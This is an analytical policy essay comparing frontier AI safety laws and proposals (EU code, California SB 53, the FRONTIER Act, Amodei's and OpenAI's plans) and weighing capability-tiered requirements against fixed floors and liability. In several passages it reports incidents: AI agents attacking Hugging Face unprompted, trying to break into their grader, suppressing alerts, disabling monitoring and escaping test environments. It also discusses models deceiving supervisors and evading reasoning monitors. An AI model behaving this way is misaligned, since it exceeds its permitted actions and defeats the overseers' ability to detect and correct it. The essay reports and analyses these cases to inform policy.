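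A signatory must define risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards each tier will need and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market or recall it.

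This is close to a full set of cumulative requirements, except that each developer chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. The code does set a minimum for security. A signatory must protect its models against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It can phase in the protections as the model becomes more capable.

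Some duties get lighter when a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
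- There is no other reason to think that it is materially riskier.

The developer then doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model meets the conditions for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months. These conditions prevent the naming trick from the earlier example, in which a developer released model B as "A.1". Model A scored 40 on the biological-weapons test and B scored 65, so B wouldn't qualify whatever its developer called it. An update that still scored 40 would probably qualify.

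The code seems to prevent a developer from splitting a large improvement into many small ones, with each model serving as the reference for the next. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that received the lighter treatment has skipped part of it. But the wording isn't explicit, and the European AI Office, which receives the reports, would have to insist on the strict reading. However, models that were on the market before the code came out can serve as references without a full assessment, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

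The code also sets a relative threshold for its security duties, which don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But as better open models are released, the exemption covers more models, even if releasing the open ones was a mistake.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter meant it for 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add criteria based on capability. If it does neither, the AI Office could spend much of its time on models far behind the frontier.

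### When a company weakens its framework

California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them change those frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that any model scoring 60 or more on a biological-weapons test will have security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing it. The company then trains a model that scores 65, but the security isn't ready. Releasing the model anyway would break the law, but the company can first raise the threshold to 75, release the model the same day, and explain the change up to a month later. The law doesn't set a minimum threshold or require the state to approve the change.

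Publishing the change still has some value, because employees, journalists and legislators can read the justification and object. But such a law can only hold a company to its current commitments. It also gives the company a reason to promise less, since a strict or precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. This may be why Anthropic keeps its California compliance framework separate from its more detailed scaling policy.

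Illinois's audits won't solve this problem by themselves, because the auditor checks whether a company complies with its framework, and a company can comply fully with a weak one. In Europe, a signatory's framework must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so a company probably couldn't defend a weak framework by pointing to equally weak ones elsewhere. A signatory must also give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a list of what changed and why.

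SB 53's defenders could reply that it was never meant to settle how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes it as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and has public bodies check their claims. That was a sensible way to start when nobody knew which safeguards to require. But it only works as a first step, and the report itself argues that further policy should follow SB 53. If legislators don't turn the evidence into firmer requirements, companies will continue to decide how safe their models must be.

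### Models used only inside a company

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that uses a new model only to write code or to help train its successor never has to publish a release report on it. The public may never learn about that model's risks. If a large developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in September, the public may learn nothing about its risks for eight months.

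SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The company's models could become much more capable between summaries, and SB 53 does not require the company to wait for a reply before it continues using them.

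Illinois also requires regular summaries, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that frameworks there must address internal use. New York's statement comes earlier, before development begins, but it identifies the company and its owners and doesn't describe the model.

California's definition of an incident leaves another gap. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. If a model broke out of a test and attacked another company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it unless the attack caused catastrophic harm or the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the EU's code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Such breaches include a model copying its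 own weights out of the company.

The EU's code covers models before release, but less thoroughly than afterwards. Developers have to run simpler tests during development and protect unreleased weights. The full assessment and the report to the AI Office are generally not due until the model goes on the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for a long time before it had to report fully to the authorities.

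### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Under its "Cumulative obligations" section, a "large" developer keeps every duty of an ordinary frontier developer, and a "very large" one keeps the duties of both lower tiers.

All three developer tiers in the FRONTIER Act start with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A large developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends the focus on spending as a way to spare smaller companies. Because the bill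 also requires revenue, a start-up that spent $20 billion on AI development but had no sales would remain in the lowest tier.

At the lowest tier, companies publish release reports and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers also write a framework, register with the Commerce Department, report on internal use every three months, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their framework. Very large developers must also hire a government-licensed assessor to examine internal use and judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The assessor reports at least every six months, and within seven days if it concludes that a new ability invalidates its earlier findings. The developer then has a week to say what it will do about the problem.

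This is a step towards requirements that rise with capability. An assessor could tell a company that the safeguards suitable for its last model are inadequate for the next one, and the company couldn't avoid that judgment by rewriting its framework. A Commerce official would also set minimum requirements for all frameworks and review them every year.

The assessor's standard is less reassuring. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The more useful a model is, the more risk this standard allows. Aviation limits are fixed, so a plane isn't allowed to be less safe because it carries more passengers. The developer also probably knows more than anyone about the expected benefits, so it would have a strong position in any argument about them.

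The Commerce official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. So an efficient and dangerous model, such as model B in the earlier example, trained with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, would stay outside the law until Congress changed it.

The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The power would apply even to a start-up without sales. But a model can need much stronger safeguards long before the danger is imminent, and an emergency order is a poor substitute for a safety level that sets out those safeguards in advance.

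The July version would also stop states from imposing their own duties of this kind. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would displace only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

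### Proposals based on capability

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's framework would apply "heightened review and oversight" to systems that have dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set the standards. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies comply. Cantwell hasn't defined the dangerous capabilities or decided what happens to a company that disobeys. Capabilities are the right kind of trigger for stricter review, but her plan doesn't yet set the levels at which it would apply. Amodei's proposal to let authorities block a model whose safety hasn't kept pace with its capabilities has the same weakness.

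The federal government has already reacted to a model's capabilities without any such law. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a review before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. The same month, the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Without capability levels set in advance, a developer can't know what will trigger a restriction or which safeguards would avoid it. The accord that President Trump reached with AI companies in September is voluntary, so it doesn't fill this gap.

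### What the midterms change

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing, and Cantwell is likely to lead the Senate committee that handles much of AI policy. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because they want to keep their own powers over the subject.

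The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

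A compromise is possible because each side wants something from federal legislation. The administration has asked Congress for light national rules that would displace state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate committee, has said he wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety and that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws. The July FRONTIER Act offered outside assessment in return for that kind of preemption. Trahan's new version would let stricter state laws survive, which would give Republicans less reason to vote for it.

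State legislatures may therefore act first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. New York and Illinois have already built quickly on California's law. Another state could add something all three laws lack, such as a minimum standard for frameworks or duties that depend on what a model can do.

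## The case for requirements that rise with capability

The case for cumulative requirements rests on four claims: more capable models can do more harm; a single rule for all models would be too strict for weak ones or too lax for strong ones; developers who know the levels in advance can have safeguards ready in time; and only a law can make every competitor comply. People who accept all four claims still disagree about who should set the levels and whether there should be a limit that no developer may pass.

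### More capable models can do more harm

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as ready to act against its developer's intentions could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

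The date and the damage are one man's guess, but the comparison behind them is harder to dismiss. The same mistake by a developer could cause harmless embarrassment with one model and a disaster with a more capable one.

Greater capability can also weaken existing safeguards. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out while it solves a problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company that kept the same safeguards could therefore have less protection against a more dangerous model.

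Models are also improving faster. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of this to help from AI itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that humans might be more likely to lose control of AI if it eventually builds its own successors without people (full *recursive self-improvement*).

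A model's capability sets how much harm it could do, and its safeguards affect how likely that harm is. A more capable model therefore does not always do more harm. Amodei stresses in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and protect their models. So the first claim supports requiring better safeguards for stronger models, rather than simply opposing them.

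### One rule can't suit every model

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only two of ten developers have models that could help someone build a weapon. Basic testing and reporting cost each developer $1 million a year, and the full set of safeguards, including the basics, costs each developer $50 million a year.

| Rule | Yearly cost to all ten | Dangerous models without full safeguards |
|---|---|---|
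| Basics for everyone | $10 million | 2 |
| Full safeguards for everyone | $500 million | 0 |
| Two levels | $108 million | 0 |

Two levels of requirements give the public the same protection as requiring full safeguards from every developer, at about a fifth of the cost, provided somebody can tell which two models are dangerous. The saving shrinks as other developers catch up, and if all eight of them reach the higher level, the total cost returns to $500 million. For companies behind the frontier, levels mostly postpone the cost until their models need the safeguards.

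METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* illustrates what the lower level could involve. A company well behind the frontier would run only low-cost tests as long as its models stayed below a set standard of general ability, such as that of the best models of early 2024, and scored much lower than those models and human experts on tests of hazardous abilities. The company would add more thorough tests and safeguards once its models were no longer so far behind.

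The same reasoning applies to one company over several years. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) described a dilemma for policymakers: premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting could mean tolerating high risk. Levels reduce this dilemma because a legislature can start with light duties without committing to keep them light. Amodei thinks early calls to slow AI development, in 2023, made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks. Strict rules for those models would have protected few people, but rules suited to them would be far too weak now.

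### Developers need time to build safeguards

If a safeguard takes a year to build and capability doubles every four months, a developer that starts work only when its model crosses a threshold will finish when its models are eight times as capable. Announcing the threshold a year before models reach it lets the developer finish on time. Google adopted this principle for its own models in 2024 in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which includes preparing plans "in advance" for when a model reaches each capability level. The 2026 version still starts from such levels.

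A developer without advance notice can face a sudden ban. This happened to Anthropic in June, when export controls were imposed on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

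Even with published levels, the two sides might have argued about the flaw, since Anthropic said less capable rival models could do the same thing. The government could also still have used export controls again. But published levels would let a developer prepare, giving it a better chance of avoiding such problems.

### Promises bind only the companies that keep them

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that voluntary levels are weak because one company's retreat can be enough to put the public in danger. If each of five developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The real chance may be lower, because each company that breaks its promise gives the others a reason to do the same.

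OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and says it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's record also suggests that promises are easily broken. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the third version of the company's scaling policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

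Amodei has gradually moved from calling for transparency to calling for enforcement. In June 2025 he asked Congress only to make developers publish their testing and safety plans. He already suspected that companies might become less open as their models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In January 2026 he still thought transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June 2026 he wanted a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the FAA's power over aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow.

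A legislature that has to pass a new law for each generation of models will probably always be late. This is a good reason to put several levels of safety requirements into one law, so that the legislature needs to act only once and an agency can apply the higher levels as models become more capable.

Even a US law that covered every American developer would not bind Chinese ones. Anthropic concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and blocking remote access to data centres from there. He expects this to preserve the American lead and give developers room to be careful.

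### How the main proposals differ

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 share some of this reasoning, but only Amodei and OpenAI clearly call for safety requirements that rise with capability.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Do requirements rise with capability? | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Assess risks, undergo testing, admit evaluators, wait before using a new model to improve others | Yes, at thresholds set by an agency | Public authorities |
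| OpenAI's statement | Show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold | Yes, with a limit that can move | Not stated |
| Hassabis's standards body | Submit models for review before release | No levels set out; start-ups and academic systems exempt | The body, once passing its tests became compulsory |
| Coalition letter to the Senate | Meet government standards and undergo independent audits | Not stated | Not stated |

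In November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. The first would require companies to assess risks and make serious incidents public. The second would require testing and auditing by the government or by third parties it licenses. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Under the third, independent evaluators would work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks, with access similar to an employee's.

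The fourth principle is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The fifth is a limit on the pace of development. Amodei considered restricting the computing power that companies use to increase capability, but preferred to let authorities block models whose safety hasn't kept up.

The waiting period would have the greatest effect if AI made research much faster. Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs four months to build each model and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 90-day wait would cut its output from three models a year to about 1.7. If AI reduced the building time to one month, the company could make twelve models a year without the wait but only three with it. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try voluntarily would allow about eight.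 The real effect would be smaller than in this example, because the company could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was keeping to the wait. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. Amodei's proposal depends heavily on the evaluators inside the companies, but according to thezvi, developers aren't giving these evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

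Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer, American or foreign, could offer it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day.

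Hassabis's plan would be quicker to start than a new federal agency because its voluntary stage needs no law. But Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He notes that comparable international bodies in banking and finance worked because non-compliance carried penalties. A review just before release would also come too late to address risks from the developer's internal use of the model.

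The coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September trusts the companies least. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, including before internal use, and for a federal law that lets states go further. They called these measures a minimum but didn't ask for requirements that rise with capability, so Congress could meet their demands with a single fixed standard. Their letter supports the claim that only law binds everyone, but not the rest of the argument.

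Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about who should be able to stop a model. In October, both companies advised California's governor on strengthening the state's AI laws. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic wanted the attorney general to be able to ask a court to halt a model's release, internal use or further development if it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. OpenAI supported auditors inside companies and ways to shut models down, but not these court orders.

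### Whether the levels should end in a limit

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They also want a limit on how much smarter than people a *superintelligence*, an AI far beyond human ability, may become. The limit could rise as confidence in safety methods increases and human abilities grow.

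OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with a combination of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so they would have to agree on a method before a common threshold could work.

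Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that Altman and Brockman think a limit is necessary because humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. People can rely on a safeguard only if someone can check that it works. If nobody can follow what the model is doing, a developer can add more safeguards but can't tell whether any of them still work.

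A little arithmetic shows how extra safeguards can stop helping. Suppose each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that with probability *q* something defeats all of them at once, such as a model that understands its supervisors well enough to deceive them. The chance that every safeguard fails is then

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ.

If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is zero, three safeguards reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent. If *q* is 5 per cent, three safeguards leave a risk of about 5.1 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it below 5 per cent. If *q* rises as models move further beyond human understanding, the risk will eventually be too high however many safeguards the developer adds.

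Some supporters of a limit also object to handing control to AI even if no accident occurs. Altman and Brockman reject even a gradual handover, and Altman has said, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A regime whose levels were based only on the risk of catastrophe might permit a future in which people were safe and comfortable but no longer made the important decisions.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes powerful AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that this was wrong. This is a serious gap, because a developer that plans to stop if it finds danger needs some idea of what evidence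 to look for.

A better answer from advocates of levels is that a level nobody can meet already acts as a limit. If developers must show that a model will stay under human control before they train it, and nobody knows how to show this, they can't train it. Altman took a similar position at the UN Security Council in September. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he said developers shouldn't train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. To meet such a level, researchers would have to find a way to reduce *q* in the formula, because adding more safeguards of the same kind wouldn't help.

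If the developer bears the burden of proof, a system of levels comes close to the ban that some of Amodei's critics want on AI too powerful for humans to control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to trust the person who decides if the developer has proved its case, since that person may be under great commercial or political pressure to say yes. A ban would leave less room for that judgement, although someone would still have to decide which models it covered.

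Any limit would also be hard to enforce. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reports that their reasons included the falling cost of building it and the growing number of developers. In November 2025, the company said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without robust ways to control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. OpenAI now supports a limit, but it has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

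### Specifying safeguards before the model exists

The weakest claim in the argument is that developers can have the next level's safeguards ready in time. They can prepare safeguards only if someone can specify them, and the companies' own frameworks suggest that this is difficult. Google's framework doesn't specify the measures for each level of security because the company expects them to "evolve substantially", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic wrote it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and instead kept a list of worrying abilities that it shared only with selected organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety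 Frameworks* criticised Anthropic's first policy because its open-ended safety levels could make the risks harder to govern.

How much regulators can specify in advance depends on the danger. Protection against theft is the easiest to specify, because human thieves don't become more skilled just because the model has improved. The EU's code can therefore describe the attackers that a developer must keep out, including their number and budget. That description becomes less reliable if AI helps the thieves or if the model itself tries to escape. Protection against misuse is harder to specify, but biologists already know many of the steps in making a pathogen, so a developer can build filters for those subjects before it has a model that could help.

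Specifying requirements in advance works badly for loss of control. Suppose a regulator had decided a few years ago that the next level required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning. If Brockman is right, that safeguard could become less effective just as models reached that level. Amodei's own argument supports the same conclusion. He says that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", but they too may be a poor guide to their successors.

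Karnofsky accepts that early safety commitments will be vague and poorly justified. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company tests in practice and keeps improving. Mature knowledge could easily take decades to develop, so he would judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a company can also revise its framework to make it easier to meet, so someone outside the company needs to check whether the revisions weaken the requirements.

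A regulator could instead specify the result and leave the method open, for example by requiring the developer to show that its model can't escape supervision. However, advance notice would then be much less useful, since the developer would know what it had to prove but not what evidence would be enough. To give developers something to build towards, the regulator could publish a draft of the next level's tests and safeguards and update it after each new model. If nobody knew how to meet the requirement by the time a developer wanted to train the model, the developer would have to wait.

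## The case for a fixed floor, and for liability alone

A legislature may do better not to prescribe safeguards for the next level if nobody can yet say which ones it needs. People who hold this view disagree about the alternative. Some want a fixed floor that requires developers to disclose their safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits, however capable their models are. Others would leave safety to courts, existing law and customers, and particularly oppose requiring government approval before release.

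### Collecting evidence first

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he also commissioned advice on what to do next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, was the result, and it based its principles on "trust but verify". SB 53 follows the same approach. As Singer and colleagues explain in their Carnegie report, the law is meant to gather evidence before legislators commit to rules that may not work.

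Waiting to set a requirement makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to correct. Suppose a legislature can require one of two safeguards today, and has an even chance of picking the one that doesn't work. If it would need three years to correct the mistake, acting now leaves the public unprotected for 1.5 years on average. Waiting a year to find out which safeguard works leaves the public unprotected for one year. But if an agency could swap the safeguards within six months, acting now would leave the public unprotected for only three months on average, which is better than waiting.

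So the argument for waiting is much stronger against detailed statutes than against levels that an agency can revise. Even against statutes it is weak in one respect, because a legislature that needs three years to correct a law may need just as long to pass a stricter one once the evidence is available.

Supporters of a floor expect to learn which safeguards companies use, how those safeguards fail, and whether companies keep their promises. For example, if eight of ten reported escapes from test environments began with an internet connection, legislators would have a good reason to require developers to disconnect test environments from the internet.

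Something like this may already be happening. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the data scientist Lorica (2026) says he is cautious about new rules and prefers to apply existing law industry by industry. But after this year's incidents, he supports concrete security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and mandatory reports of serious incidents involving internal models. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access during training and adding several layers of isolation, so a law could now specify such measures. Lorica is much less convinced by a ban on recursive self-improvement, because nobody has defined the term. He asks whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline.

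Disclosure reveals common failures better than rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, there would still be a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of three years without one. A legislature that waited for a catastrophe before tightening the rules could mistake good luck for safety. It has to learn from near misses, so the definition of a reportable incident matters a great deal.

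This view's logic supports a stricter duty once there is good evidence that a safeguard works and that some companies won't adopt it voluntarily. Repeated incidents with the same cause would count as evidence, and so would audits that found companies ignoring their own frameworks. If a danger is too severe to learn about by trial and error, test results showing that a model could cause it should be enough.

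California's government already thinks the evidence justifies stricter rules. On 18 November, Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These incidents support the testing and shutdown proposals fairly directly, but the case for the cap relies more on forecasts.

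None of this is law yet. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan, and he expects a court challenge to be a bigger danger to it than Congress.

### A modest law that passes

The practical argument for a fixed floor is that legislatures will enact one. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones became law, and that bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they moved through the legislature. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, lost a provision that would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models. After California passed SB 53, New York's bill and one in Massachusetts quickly became more like it, which CSIS suggests may be a "lock-in effect".

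A modest law in force does more good than a strong one that a governor vetoes. But the fate of these bills is evidence about politics rather than safety. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. A floor can also become a ceiling if every later legislature treats the first compromise as the most it can get. Illinois kept its compulsory audits, so this isn't inevitable.

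A more serious problem is that a law can reveal a danger without giving anyone the power to act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer which discloses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has no duty to reduce it. Similarly, CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model, and that another company might have released the model to everyone.

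Supporters of a floor can answer that prosecutors may be able to use what companies disclose. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, draws on OpenAI's own admission that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But if a company's admissions can be used in a lawsuit against it, its lawyers will advise it to publish less, so disclosure has to be compulsory.

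### Leaving safety to courts and customers

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, rejects an approval regime altogether. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his reply to Amodei's call to slow down. Sacks says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He adds that they have selfish reasons to be careful, since they would face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably.

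He also objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Approval could weaken liability if a company could tell a court that its model had met the official standard. Two California laws from September include a mild version of this. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they leave audits voluntary but that, under one of them, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability.

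Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, puts more weight on customers. He argues that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (*Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, Hindustan Times). As evidence, he cites Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also supports independent evaluators and regards their use as the industry's best practice.

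According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Trump opposes both a slowdown and binding AI regulation. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's main concern is winning the race with China, so its position is not really an argument for liability. That position also wavered after Mythos, when Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of letting companies release such models only once they were "proven safe".

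Liability has an attraction that its defenders could stress more: it can tighten by itself as models become more capable. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes should buy a safeguard whenever

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents an average of $50 million of damage a year and isn't worth buying. If a more capable model could do $1 trillion of damage, the same safeguard prevents an average of $500 million a year, and the company should buy it. No legislature has to define a level, and the company can look for a cheaper safeguard that works as well.

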